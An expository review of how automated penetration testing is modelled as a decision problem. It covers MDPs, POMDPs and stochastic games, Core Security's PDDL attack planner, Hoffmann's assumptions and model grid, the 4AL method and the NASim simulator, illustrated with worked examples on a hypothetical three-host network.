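# Modelling Attackers and Defenders in AI-Driven Automated Penetration Testing

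## Penetration testing as a decision problem with two sides

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system or network, meant to find weaknesses before an unauthorised attacker can use them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *CHECK penetration testing*, defines it as a way of gaining assurance in a system's security by trying to breach it as an adversary might. Without authorisation the test would be a crime, so the paperwork is completed before testing begins. CREST's *A guide for running an effective Penetration Testing programme* (2022), written for the clients of testing firms, calls for a signed scope statement that specifies which systems may be tested, which kinds of test are prohibited and who will do the work.

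Automated penetration testing uses software to do some or all of a tester's job. Tools for single steps, such as scanning a network for running services, date from the 1990s, but choosing the next step is harder to automate. Simon, Libin and Mees (2025), in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, identify this as the main difficulty because a tester has only partial information, chooses from a very large set of possible actions and may not see the consequences of a choice until much later. Researchers therefore treat the test as a decision problem in which an attacker (often called the red agent) takes a sequence of actions to gain control of machines. They differ over whether the problem also needs a defender, which many sources call the blue agent, to detect, block or undo the attacker's work.

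The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US standards agency NIST, divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Discovery begins with reconnaissance, in which the tester scans for hosts, the individual machines on the network, and learns what software they run. An exploit then uses a flaw in that software to gain access to a host. This often gives only an ordinary user's rights, so the tester tries to gain administrator access on the same machine, which is called privilege escalation. Lateral movement means using one controlled host to enter another, typically one that a firewall hides from the outside. Each new host reveals more of the network, so the attack phase loops back into discovery. According to NIST, most tests look for combinations of flaws that together give more access than any single flaw would, so the order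 of the steps matters as much as the flaws themselves.

Tests also differ in what the tester knows at the start. In a black-box test, the client provides no information. In a grey-box test, the client provides limited information, such as a login, and in a white-box test it provides everything, including network maps and access to the developers. CREST reports that most clients choose white-box or grey-box tests because they make better use of paid time. It adds that black-box testing can mislead, because a determined attacker may do enough reconnaissance to know about as much as an insider.

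Defenders' knowledge of the test also varies. NIST distinguishes overt tests, which the organisation's IT staff know about, from covert ones, which are done without their knowledge but with senior management's approval. Covert tests show how well staff detect and respond to an attack, but overt tests are cheaper, less risky and more common. CREST also advises clients with intrusion detection or prevention systems to make exceptions so that these do not significantly block the testing. In many real tests, then, the defender partly holds back, so a model with no defender is more justified than it might seem, though it is still a poor model of a real intrusion.

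### A network of three hosts

A hypothetical network has a web server, a workstation and a database. Only the web server accepts connections from the internet. The workstation is in a separate subnet (a group of hosts that a firewall separates from other groups) and accepts connections from the web server. The database, which is the target, accepts connections only from the workstation.

The network state is everything the model records at a given moment. Here it holds two facts about each host: its operating system, A or B, and the attacker's access to it, which is none, ordinary or administrator. Each host therefore has six possibilities, and the network has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 states. An action is one thing an agent can do in one step. The attacker has four per host: scan it, try the exploit for system A, try the exploit for system B, or escalate privileges. Scans and exploits require access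 to a neighbouring host, except against the web server, which the attacker can reach from the internet. Escalation requires ordinary access to the host itself. An exploit that matches the operating system works with probability 0.8, one that does not match never works, and escalation always works.

After each action, the attacker receives an observation, which is the part of the state that the action reveals. A scan reveals the operating system, and any other action reveals whether it succeeded. The attacker also receives a numerical reward and tries to maximise the total. Here, every action subtracts 1 from the total, and gaining administrator access to the database adds 100 and ends the test. A policy is the rule the attacker uses to choose its next action from what it knows.

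These elements resemble those in research software. *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel et al., 2026) penalises the attacker for each action and gives bonuses for newly discovered hosts and successful privilege escalations. Its observations contain only the outcome of the latest action.

### One decision-maker: the MDP and the POMDP

If the attacker can see the whole state, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP:

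$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the attacker's action and $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward. The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and $\sim$ means "drawn at random from". $P$ gives the probability of each next state, which under the Markov assumption depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random outcomes.

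The best policy on the example network is to use the matching exploit on the web server, then on the workstation, then on the database, and to escalate privileges there. Each exploit takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, so the whole attack takes an average of 4.75 actions and, with $\gamma=1$, earns an average total reward of 95.25.

A real tester rarely knows this much. An agent that must act without seeing the whole state faces a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It keeps a belief, a probability for each state that may be the true one, and revises it after every observation:

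$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',a)\,\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)}$$

The old belief in state $s$ is $b(s)$, and $b'(s')$ is the new belief in state $s'$ after action $a$ and observation $o$. $O(o\mid s',a)$ is the probability of that observation if $s'$ is now the true state. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1. The reward and the goal are the same as in the MDP, but the policy now chooses actions based on beliefs.

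Suppose the attacker controls the web server and believes the workstation is equally likely to run A or B. It tries the exploit for A and fails. Like a scan, the failure gives the attacker information about the workstation. The exploit fails with probability 0.2 if the workstation runs A and always fails if it runs B, so the attacker's belief in A drops from 1/2 to 0.1/0.6, or 1/6, and it should try the exploit for B next.

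An attacker who runs a proper scan first needs one action for the scan and an average of 1.25 exploit attempts, or 2.25 actions in all. An attacker who guesses, and switches to the other exploit after each failure, needs 2 attempts on average, so guessing is faster. But guessing also leads to one failure on average, compared with 0.25 when scanning first. If something on the network reacts to failures, and each failure sets the attacker back by more than a third of an action, scanning first is better.

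In these terms, a white-box test starts with all the belief on one state, a black-box test spreads it over every configuration the tester thinks possible, and a grey-box test falls between the two. The number of configurations grows exponentially with the number of hosts. Three hosts with two possible operating systems each have eight configurations, and forty such hosts have about a trillion. This is one reason many researchers use the MDP instead. Simon, Libin and Mees note that most studies give the attacker the full state even where the software offers a partial view. They agree with critics who call this an oversimplification, since gathering information is a core part of penetration testing.

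### Two decision-makers: the stochastic game

Give the example network a defender who can wipe and reinstall a host, patch a flaw or cut a connection. The next state now depends on two choices, and the problem becomes a stochastic game, also called a Markov game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. In its most common security form it reads:

$$\max_{\pi_A}\,\min_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t,d_t)\Big],\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t,d_t)$$

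The attacker's policy $\pi_A$ chooses $a_t$ and the defender's policy $\pi_D$ chooses $d_t$. The attacker receives $r$ and the defender receives $-r$, so the attacker maximises the sum that the defender minimises. The other symbols are defined as in the MDP.

A defender that follows a fixed rule $\pi_D$ depending only on the state can be modelled as part of the environment, without a game, because $P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_d \pi_D(d\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,d)$ is an ordinary MDP transition. *Research and Challenges of Reinforcement Learning in Cyber Defense Decision-Making* (2022) similarly recommends the MDP and POMDP for an attacker who treats the defence and ordinary users as part of the environment, and the Markov game for two competing agents. A game is needed when the defender can change its rule in response to the attacker's.

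Both sides also usually lack information. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) gives each player its own observations, which makes the model a partially observable stochastic game. *CSLE* (2026), which describes a platform for training security agents, contains a much smaller game of this kind. Its state has three values (no intrusion, intrusion under way, game over), the players move simultaneously, and the attacker knows the state, the defender's actions and everything the defender observes. Only the defender faces uncertainty, whereas in the penetration-testing POMDP the attacker does. Giving the attacker full information is a pessimistic assumption, so a defender that copes with it should also cope with a less informed attacker.

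The zero-sum assumption, that one side's gain is the other's loss, deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) also adopts it, and it makes the mathematics far more tractable. But a defender who takes a database offline for an afternoon harms its own organisation, and a zero-sum model counts that damage as the attacker's gain. This is about right for an attacker who wants to cause disruption, but not for one who wants to copy the data and gains nothing from the outage.

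### Learning a policy, and where to learn it

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error, without needing $P$ in advance. The agent starts by acting mostly at random, plays an episode (one attempt at the network from start to finish) and collects its rewards. From many episodes it estimates how much total reward tends to follow each action in each situation, shifts its policy towards the actions with higher estimates, and repeats. On the example network, the first episode that happens to end in the database raises the estimate for escalating there. Later episodes raise the estimate for the exploit just before it, then for earlier steps, back to the web server. Some methods, such as Q-learning, learn these estimates and choose the action with the highest one. Others adjust the policy directly. The most common of these in this field, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), keeps each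 adjustment small so that training stays stable. Under partial observability, the agent often works from a record of its past observations instead of an exact belief. In self-play, attacker and defender train against each other, so each one's progress changes the problem the other faces.

Learning to do this often takes millions of actions, so most training happens in a simulator, a program that computes the results of actions without running any real machine. For the example network, a simulator would need only a table of hosts and a random-number generator. An emulator carries out the actions on virtual machines, and a cyber range is a closed network of real or virtual machines built for attack and defence exercises. Simon, Libin and Mees note that virtual machines take time to reset before every episode, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Modeling Framework for Automated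 Penetration Testing*, add that ranges are expensive and that situations are hard to repeat exactly.

NASimJax trades detail for speed. It leaves out detection, any response by a defender and the timing of exploits, and its developers say it is not for studying active defence. Simulated success rates, such as 0.8, are also estimates, and any error in them carries over to policies trained on them.

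### The choices every modeller makes

Wang and colleagues, borrowing from control theory, put the whole subject into one equation:

$$S(t_{k+1})=f\big[S(t_k),\,A(t_k),\,W(t_k),\,t_k\big]$$

$S(t_k)$ is the state at step $k$, with separate parts for the network, the attacker and the defender. $A(t_k)$ holds both sides' actions. $W(t_k)$ represents chance, including hardware failures, user errors and whether an exploit happens to work, and $t_k$ is the time, which allows for scheduled events. The function $f$ computes the next state from these. Averaging over $W$ gives the stochastic game's $P$. Without the defender's actions, the equation describes the one-sided models.

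To use the equation, a modeller has to specify what each side can see. For the attacker, this means choosing between white-, grey- and black-box testing. Wang and colleagues assume that defenders see their whole network but usually not the attacker in it, and that both sides' observations contain errors, including missed detections and false alarms. According to the 2022 survey, however, large networks change too quickly for anyone to have a complete view in real time.

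The modeller must next choose which actions each side can take. Wang and colleagues separate isolated actions, which an agent can take at any time, from coordinated ones, where the outcome of one action is a precondition for another. For example, the attacker must enter the workstation before attacking the database. Their static defence is a set of fixed measures, such as firewall rules, which the simplest models represent only as a lower success rate for the attacker's exploits. In dynamic defence, the defender has a list of actions and can respond to what happens.

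Each side's rewards depend on its objective. An attacker that wants quick access to the database looks for the shortest path. An attacker rewarded for every flaw it finds will keep testing hosts it has already entered, and one that wants to stay hidden for months will take extra steps to cover its tracks. The defender's reward has to weigh the benefit of stopping an intrusion against the disruption this causes.

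Scenarios also differ in what can change the network. Wang and colleagues call a scenario static if nothing alters the target network. It is semi-dynamic if attackers or defenders can alter the network, for instance by patching the workstation or cutting its link to the database. It is dynamic if the network also changes by itself, as when employees switch machines off at night or addresses rotate on a schedule. The attacker's gains don't count as changes, so a scenario in which the attacker has seized all three hosts is still static if the network's machines, software and connections are unchanged.

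For their review, Wang and colleagues searched three databases of academic literature (Web of Science, Scopus and IEEE Xplore) for work from the 1990s onwards. They screened the results twice and kept 65 studies for their relevance, rigour, academic impact and recency. At least two researchers checked each study, and 33 of the 65 date from 2020 to 2024. They sorted all of them along four dimensions:

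| Dimension | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| What the study automates | carrying out technical steps 17, deciding on an attack strategy 43, both 5 |
| How it describes hosts | invented numerical scores 10, realistic software and flaws 55 |
| How actions relate | isolated 29, coordinated 36 |
| How the network changes | static 43, semi-dynamic 20, dynamic 2 |

The count of 43 static studies is somewhat generous because it includes five entries, among them the tools Nmap, Nessus and Metasploit, that have no scenario of their own. The reviewers class them as static because people normally use such tools in isolated networks. Excluding them lowers the static share only from 66 to 63 per cent. The selection of works matters more. The reviewers chose 65 that they judged representative, so the proportions describe a curated sample and not the whole field. They also had a stake in the gap they found,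 since the same paper introduces AutoPT-Sim, their own generator of changing networks.

Even so, only two of the 65 studies are dynamic, and both are limited in scope. Applebaum and colleagues (2017) add simulated ordinary users who open a single set of connections per round, on networks of 11 to 21 hosts. Li and colleagues (2024) define their network changes carefully but test them on only ten nodes.

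## Core Security's planner and the attacker who does not know the network

Core Security, a company that makes penetration-testing software, has used an automatic attack planner commercially since 2010. Its tool Core Impact gives testers a library of ready-made exploits, which held about 700 by March 2010. Sarraute (2013), in *Automated Attack Planning*, a doctoral thesis based on work at the company, recalls that one question behind the project was how to put more expert knowledge into the software so that users would need less of their own. Core Impact is still on the market, and the *Core Impact Technical Datasheet* describes Core Security as part of Fortra.

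The planner has no defender, and its attacker knows the whole network in advance. Most later researchers tried to remove the simplification that the attacker has full knowledge, but deliberately continued to leave out the defender.

### Exploits as planning actions

Classical planning is a branch of AI in which a program receives a complete description of a starting situation, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. The program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

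*Attack Planning in the Real World* (Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte, 2013; first presented in 2010) turned exploits into such actions. An exploit's preconditions are that the attacker controls a source host, that this host can connect to the target in the required way, and that the target runs the exact operating system and service the exploit was written for. Its effects are that the attacker controls the target and that the total running time increases by the exploit's average duration, which Core Security measured in its own test suite. A remote exploit that works on several operating systems needs a separate action for each, so almost 300 remote exploits became about 1,800 actions.

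A conversion program writes these actions, along with everything the tool knows about the network, in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard input format for planners. An off-the-shelf planner looks for a sequence of actions with a low total running time, and the tool carries it out on the real network. One plan in the paper passes through four intermediate hosts and uses five different exploits. PDDL is still used for this purpose. *CVE2AP* (2026) uses language models to generate attack paths in PDDL, and *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) combines language-model agents with a planner.

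Core Security chose a variant of Metric-FF, a planner written by Jörg Hoffmann, who also advised the company. In *Simulated Penetration Testing*, Hoffmann (2015) reports that in practice the tool is valuable mainly for finding attacks and much less for executing them. It shows security staff where to look in a network too large to check by hand, so an inaccurate plan wastes their time.

### Five assumptions and a shortest path

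Hoffmann identifies five simplifying assumptions in the planner's model:

1. **Known network graph.** The attacker knows which hosts can connect to which.
2. **Known host configurations.** The attacker knows what software every host runs.
3. **Static network.** No action changes the connections or the configurations.
4. **Monotonic actions.** The attacker can gain control of hosts but never lose it.
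5. **Actions are hops.** Every exploit takes the attacker from one controlled host to one new host, and does nothing else.

Even a company testing its own network cannot realistically know every configuration, because users install and update software themselves. Hoffmann considers the static network a mild assumption. An attacker sometimes changes a setting on one host to make a further exploit possible, but a modeller can represent the altered host as an additional host. The modeller can treat privilege escalation the same way, representing administrator access to the database as a hop to a second copy of it.

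The model has no defender among its players, and monotonicity also rules out the kind of defender introduced earlier, who can take back a host by wiping it. Monotonicity seems natural, though, if an attack is an accumulation of passwords and access rights.

Together, the assumptions reduce an attack on a single target to a shortest-path problem. Connections and configurations never change, so the program can check them once, before the search, and delete every exploit that cannot work. Each remaining exploit has one precondition that can still change (the attacker controls the source host) and one effect that matters (the attacker controls the destination host). Each exploit is therefore an arrow from one host to another, with its cost as the length, and the lowest-cost attack is the shortest path from the internet to the target.

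Suppose each hop in the three-host network has a working exploit that takes 10 minutes. A direct connection from the web server to the database is also open, but the only exploit that works over it takes 45 minutes. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths, repeatedly picks the remaining host that can be reached in the least total time. It reaches the web server at 10 minutes, the workstation at 20 and the database at 30, and it rejects the direct route, which takes 55.

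This problem doesn't require a full planner. Hoffmann explains that Core Security uses one because it took less work than writing its own solver, accepts several targets, can suggest several attacks, and leaves room for more detailed actions later. Having many targets also makes the problem harder, since the attacker then needs the tree of routes with the lowest total weight that connects them all.

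The planner's approach grew out of attack graphs, which Phillips and Swiler introduced in 1998. Attack graphs also break attacks into small actions with preconditions and effects, but they usually serve to show a security team all the important routes into a network, while a planner looks for one or a few good ones. Researchers have used the term "attack graph" for several things, including the list of actions and the full set of situations those actions can produce.

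Cody (2022), in *A Layered Reference Model for Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, gives the growth of the full set as $2^n$ for $n$ hosts. Monotonicity, the assumption that the attacker never loses anything it has gained, greatly reduces this growth because the order in which the attacker gained its assets no longer matters, so the graph can record each asset once. Cody lists growth rates of $n^3$, $n^2$ and $n \log n$ for three later methods, of which the $n^2$ method is the widely used tool MulVAL. Planners instead find a path without building the whole graph, and Lucangeli Obes and colleagues report that theirs can handle hundreds of hosts and exploits.

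A related tool, the attack tree, is a hierarchy of known attacks that a person writes and a computer annotates with costs and probabilities. It is easy to compute with, but it cannot reveal combinations its writer did not foresee, and finding those is the main reason to plan.

Although one long-lived commercial product has used formal planning, *AEGIS* (2026) still describes the real-world deployment of such planning as limited.

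### Hidden configurations and the decision to give up

Core Security's tool handles unknown configurations by scanning the network thoroughly, then planning for the most plausible one. In *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, first presented in 2012, Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013) object that the scans take time, generate network traffic and still leave some uncertainty, which the planner ignores.

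Sarraute had already tried a remedy that needed less computation, a planner that gives each exploit a probability of success. It handled up to 1,000 hosts, but it treated exploits as independent of one another and still left the scanning to an earlier phase. It also treated each exploit's outcome as random, when the outcome depends almost entirely on what the target is running. The attacker is unsure because it does not know the configuration, and repeating the exploit on the same host will give the same result.

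The 2012 model therefore makes the configurations a hidden part of the state. For each host, the state records whether the attacker controls it, can reach it, or neither. If the attacker does not control the host, the state also records the relevant programs, whether they are vulnerable, and whether anything has crashed. The network's connections and firewall rules are known and fixed, so the state leaves them out. A scan returns an observation and changes nothing. An exploit succeeds if the configuration is right and fails otherwise. A small number of exploits crash the target when they fail.

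A successful exploit earns the value of the host. Each action has one cost for its duration and another for its risk of detection. A terminate action ends the attack at no cost, and the attacker should take it when no remaining action is worth its cost, so the model can represent an attacker who gives up and looks elsewhere. The detection cost is the only part of the model that reflects a defender, and the researchers set it to zero in their worked example.

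*Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013), an earlier version from 2011, shows how single actions change the attacker's belief. The target runs one of two versions of Windows. On either version, a certain port is closed, open with nothing useful behind it, or open with a file-sharing service that is either safe or vulnerable. That makes eight configurations, each initially with probability 1/8. A scan that identifies the Windows version leaves four of them at 1/4 each, and a scan that finds the port open leaves six at 1/6 each. A failed exploit rules out only the one configuration in which it would have worked, leaving seven at 1/7 each.

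The attacker first needs an initial belief. Sarraute and colleagues assume that the last test, $T$ days ago, identified every configuration exactly. They model each program since then as a Markov chain, a random process in which the program has an estimated probability each day of being updated or staying the same. Running the chains for $T$ days gives the probability of each configuration now.

One of their examples shows how such a belief helps the attacker decide when to stop. The attacker has two exploits for different programs on the same host, and a memory protection in the operating system blocks both. The protection was off at the last test, but 30 days later the attacker believes with more than 70 per cent probability that someone has turned it on. Success is worth 100 and each action subtracts 10. Once a scan has found the first program's port open, the second exploit has about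 a 20 per cent chance of working and an expected value of 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. If the attacker tries the first exploit and it fails, the protection is probably on. The second exploit's chance then drops to about 5 per cent and its expected value to −5, so the attacker stops. Classical planning cannot produce this behaviour, because its plan is complete before the first action.

### What the solver could manage

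Sarraute and colleagues gave the 2011 model to SARSOP, a program that finds approximate solutions to POMDPs. SARSOP's running time grew exponentially with both the number of machines and the number of exploits. It found solutions for seven machines, but the model for eight had 6,562 states and a 71-megabyte description, and SARSOP used up the computer's 3 gigabytes of memory while reading it.

Hoffmann later summarised the experiments as showing that models of more than one host were infeasible. This is too strong for the smallest models, in which each machine had a single target application, but fair for realistic ones. The host with the memory protection has 19 possible conditions, so ten such hosts have about six trillion combinations.

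A single target was far easier. With 10 or 20 days since the last test, the solver handled 50 exploits with no sign of a limit. Longer gaps made the problem harder at first, but after enough time most programs have probably reached their latest version, so the uncertainty shrinks again.

The researchers therefore used POMDPs for individual hosts only and assembled the results with a method they call 4AL, for its four levels of abstraction:

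- At the top, it divides the network wherever a single subnet is the only way through to the subnets behind it. It works backwards from the far end and adds the value of whatever lies behind such a subnet to the reward for entering it.
- Where several subnets offer alternative routes, it evaluates each path to a valuable subnet, keeps the best and counts every reward once.
- Within a subnet, it tries each host as the first one to attack through the firewall. The others are then open to attack from the inside.
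- For each individual host, it builds a POMDP and solves it, storing the result for reuse.

Without the direct connection, the three-host network is a chain. Suppose each host has one possible flaw, present with probability 0.8 on the web server, 0.5 on the workstation and 0.3 on the database. Each exploit attempt subtracts 1 from the attacker's reward, and controlling the database adds 100. Attacking the database is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 1 = 29. That becomes the reward for entering the workstation, so attacking the workstation is worth 0.5 × 29 − 1 = 13.5, and attacking the web server is worth 0.8 × 13.5 − 1 = 9.8. On a chain like this, solving one host at a time, starting from the database, gives the same value as solving the whole network at once.

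On networks with alternative routes, the method can underestimate an attack but never overestimates it, provided the single-host solutions don't overestimate either. In tests on networks small enough for a complete POMDP, the average loss in quality was 1.96 per cent and the worst was 14.1 per cent. With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, 4AL always finished within 37 seconds.

The results are convincing on speed but less so on quality. The comparison stops at six machines, and the average loss rises with network size, reaching 4.37 per cent at six. The loss at 100 machines is unknown because there was no complete solution to compare with.

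Sarraute and colleagues named the more important comparison, with Core Security's own scan-then-plan approach, as their next step. Seven years later, *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) still called it uncertain whether the POMDP did better. The company had little reason to find out. Hoffmann remarks in the slides for a 2015 talk that customers liked the existing planner so much that Core Security was very reluctant to pay for a better one.

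### The attacker who keeps retrying

Hoffmann proposed an MDP as a compromise between the planner and the POMDP. Its state leaves out configurations, and each exploit has a fixed probability of success instead. Core Security already had suitable numbers, because it kept statistics on how often each exploit worked against hosts with a given scan result. Its planner had used them only to calculate the cost of each action.

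The database shows what goes wrong. The flaw is present with probability 0.3, so the MDP gives the exploit a success probability of 0.3 on every attempt. After $n$ attempts the attacker has succeeded with probability

$$1-(1-0.3)^n,$$

which is 0.51 after two attempts and 0.97 after ten. An attacker who keeps trying succeeds after 3.3 attempts on average and earns about 96.7. In the POMDP, the exploit always works if the flaw is present, so one failure proves that it is absent:

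$$b'(\text{flaw})=\frac{0\times 0.3}{0.7}=0.$$

Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, no matter how many have already failed, and the attack is worth 29. The MDP models a fixed fact about the database as a random outcome that is redrawn on each attempt.

Retrying does make sense if the exploit is unreliable. Suppose it works with probability 0.8 when the flaw is present. A failure then lowers the attacker's belief in the flaw from 0.3 to 0.06/0.76, or about 0.08. A second attempt is still worth making, and so is a third if the second fails, but a fourth is not. Hoffmann considers such exploits uncommon enough to ignore.

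His fix is the apply-once rule, which lets the attacker use each exploit against each host at most once. The state must then also record which exploits remain, to satisfy the Markov assumption. With this rule, the MDP gives the right answer for the database, 0.3.

The MDP can still be wrong when there are two exploits. If each has a success probability of 0.3, the MDP puts the chance that at least one works at 0.51, but the true figure is 0.3 if both depend on the same missing update. Hoffmann suggests letting a failed exploit also disable others that rely on the same property, but leaves open whether there is any guarantee of how closely this approximates the POMDP. Even so, 11 of the 12 studies of reinforcement learning for penetration testing that Cody tabulates use a fully observable MDP.

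### Nine kinds of model and four objectives

Hoffmann arranges the possible models in a grid, by how they treat the attacker's uncertainty and by what actions can do. Most cells already had an example by 2015. For example, Boddy and colleagues published a planning model of insider attacks in 2005, with actions such as looking over a colleague's shoulder, and Durkota and Lisý outlined an MDP based on attack graphs in 2014.

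| Uncertainty | Actions are hops between hosts | Attacker gains assets and never loses them | Actions can have any effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Core Security's planner | Most attack graphs | Boddy and colleagues' insider attacks |
| In the outcomes of actions | Canadian Hacker Problem | Durkota and Lisý's MDP | General MDPs |
| In the state | Canadian Hacker Problem with hidden configurations | POMDPs with accumulating assets | The 2012 POMDP |

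Hoffmann calls the MDP with hops and the apply-once rule the Canadian Hacker Problem. It adapts the Canadian Traveller Problem, in which a driver discovers on the way that some roads are blocked. The attacker has an easier time than the driver because it keeps access to every host it has entered and never needs to backtrack. The 2012 POMDP is in the last column because its exploits can crash a host.

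The grid leaves out the attacker's objective, which Hoffmann treats as a third choice. He sees little reason to limit the attacker to a fixed number of steps. Discounting later rewards is also unintuitive, because an intrusion is short, and it is unclear how users would set the rewards. Minimising the expected cost of reaching the target looks more natural, but an attack can fail permanently, so the modeller has to assign a cost to giving up.

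Suppose the attacker has two exploits for the database that fail for unrelated reasons. The quick one has a cost of 1 and works with probability 0.3, and the slow one has a cost of 10 and works with probability 0.6. After the quick one fails, the slow one is worth trying only if the cost of giving up is more than 10/0.6, or about 16.7. The predicted attack therefore depends on the cost of giving up, which nobody can observe.

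Hoffmann prefers to give the attacker a budget and maximise the probability of success within it. That probability is 0.3 with a budget of 1, 0.6 with a budget of 10, and 0.72 with a budget of 11, which lets the attacker try both exploits. The budget directly represents how strong the attacker is, and a security team can use these probabilities without agreeing on what a failed attack is worth.

### Why the defender was missing

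Hoffmann also asks why a model should include only the attacker, and says he has no conclusive answer. He wanted to start with simpler things, since a useful model of the attacker is hard enough to build without predicting a defender's responses. He also doubts that a single intrusion is a game, because once the defender notices it, he writes, "the 'game' is basically over". And companies use penetration tests to strengthen their defences before an attack, which involves no exchange of moves with an attacker.

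This fits commissioned tests better than real intrusions, because defenders often hold back during tests. It assumes that the defender recognises an attack and can then end it completely. In practice, an alarm may be false, taking a database offline interrupts service, and a defender who reinstalls one host may leave the attacker in control of another. The attacker's best plan depends on what the defender decides to do in each case.

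If detection always ended the attack, it would be easy to model. Each action could have a fixed probability of moving the attacker to a final state with a large penalty. If that probability were 0.1, a five-action attack would go undetected with probability 0.59. Sarraute and colleagues mention this approach in a 2011 paper but use a detection cost instead. At the end of the paper, they concede that the problem becomes an adversarial game if an administrator responds with counter-measures.

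One reply came from Hoffmann and his own group. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (Speicher, Steinmetz et al., 2017) gives the defender a single move, before the attack. The defender chooses fixes, such as patches or new firewall rules, within a budget, and the attacker then plans the best attack on the resulting network. Game theorists call this order of play a Stackelberg game.

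The method calculates which combinations of fixes leave the attacker with the lowest probability of success at a given cost. It must let the attacker replan around the fixes. In the shortest-path example, patching the workstation only diverts the attacker to the forgotten direct connection, so the patch delays the attack by 25 minutes but gives no real protection.

Speicher and colleagues also use the MDP and Hoffmann's preferred objective, success within a budget. Their defender is consistent with his argument because it never has to respond to an intrusion in progress. Some later researchers let the network change while the attacker works, and others trained attacker and defender against each other.

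### Where the first belief comes from

A POMDP attacker has to start with some belief about the network, and in 2015 Hoffmann called the question of how to obtain it "still wide open". The update chains are a first attempt. They assume perfect knowledge at the last test, and their probabilities are estimates that Sarraute and colleagues describe as reasonable but not realistic. They also represent the information a company's own testing tool would have, whereas an outside attacker has no report from an earlier test. Hoffmann wants the belief to reflect what different kinds of real attackers know. He suggests starting from the output of standard scanning scripts, although someone would still have to assign probabilities to everything those scans cannot detect.

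Mistakes here change what the attacker does. In the memory protection example, an exploit with a success chance below 10 per cent is not worth attempting, and one belief, 20 per cent, is above that threshold while the other, 5 per cent, is below it. If the chains overstate how quickly users turn the protection on, the simulated attacker gives up on a vulnerable host, and the client does not learn of the vulnerability.

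The hosts' configurations are also related. A company may install identical software on hundreds of workstations, so an exploit that fails on one should seem less likely to work on the others. The 2011 paper suggests building such links into the initial belief and learning them from up-to-date statistics. But 4AL solves each host separately, so it cannot use them.

*Partially Observable Contingent Planning for Penetration Testing* (Shmaryahu, Shani, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017) proposes contingent planning, which needs only a list of the possible configurations, not their probabilities. It produces a plan that branches on what the attacker observes, but the plan does not account for which flaws are more likely.

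*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) argues that language-model agents handle uncertainty implicitly, by keeping a written description of the network and ignoring the parts that no longer fit. The modeller therefore doesn't have to choose an initial belief, but there are also no stated probabilities to check or correct.

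## NASim: an attacker that learns by trial on a simulated network

Planners, MDPs and POMDPs all need someone to write down in advance what each exploit does and how often it works. In *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, an honours thesis at the University of Queensland, Jonathon Schwartz argues that such a model is hard to keep up to date because software and exploits change constantly. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the agent learns by trial what its actions do. Schwartz knew of no free simulator in which an agent could launch attacks, so the project began with building one. Schwartz and Hanna Kurniawati, the thesis supervisor, released it in 2019 as the Network Attack Simulator, or NASim. Simon and colleagues, who published the newest simulator in the NASim family in 2026, call NASim the most widely adopted simulator for this kind of training.

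An agent that trains in a simulator learns whatever the simulator's author assumed about exploits, so somebody still has to write the model. This weakens the argument for learning. The agent avoids the problem only if it trains on real machines, or if what it learned in simulation also works on them. Later work on NASim is largely about whether training in simulation carries over to real machines.

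### A network as a table

NASim divides its hosts into subnets. Hosts in the same subnet can communicate freely. A firewall on each link between subnets lets only certain services through, with separate rules for each direction. The agent cannot see these rules and learns about them only when an exploit fails.

The simulator stores the network as a table with one row, or vector, per host. According to Simon and colleagues, who extended NASim in 2025, each row starts with the host's address and three flags for whether the attacker has compromised, can reach and has discovered the host. A further flag marks sensitive hosts, which are the attacker's targets. After that, the row has a reward value, the attacker's level of access, and a column for each operating system, service and process the host might be running.

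The attacker can run four scans on each host. Three reveal the host's operating system, services and processes respectively, and the fourth, a subnet scan, finds other hosts. Each exploit works against one combination of operating system and service and gives ordinary access. Each privilege escalation works against one combination of operating system and process and gives administrator access. The process scan and privilege escalation require ordinary access to the host, and the subnet scan requires administrator access. Schwartz's first version was simpler, with one scan per host, one exploit per service and no privilege escalation.

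Each action specifies only its target. The simulator checks whether any host the attacker controls can reach that target, so the agent never chooses where to attack from. *Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing* (2022) considers this a weakness compared with the CAGE Challenge, a competition built on another simulator, where an attack runs from one host to another in the same or a neighbouring subnet.

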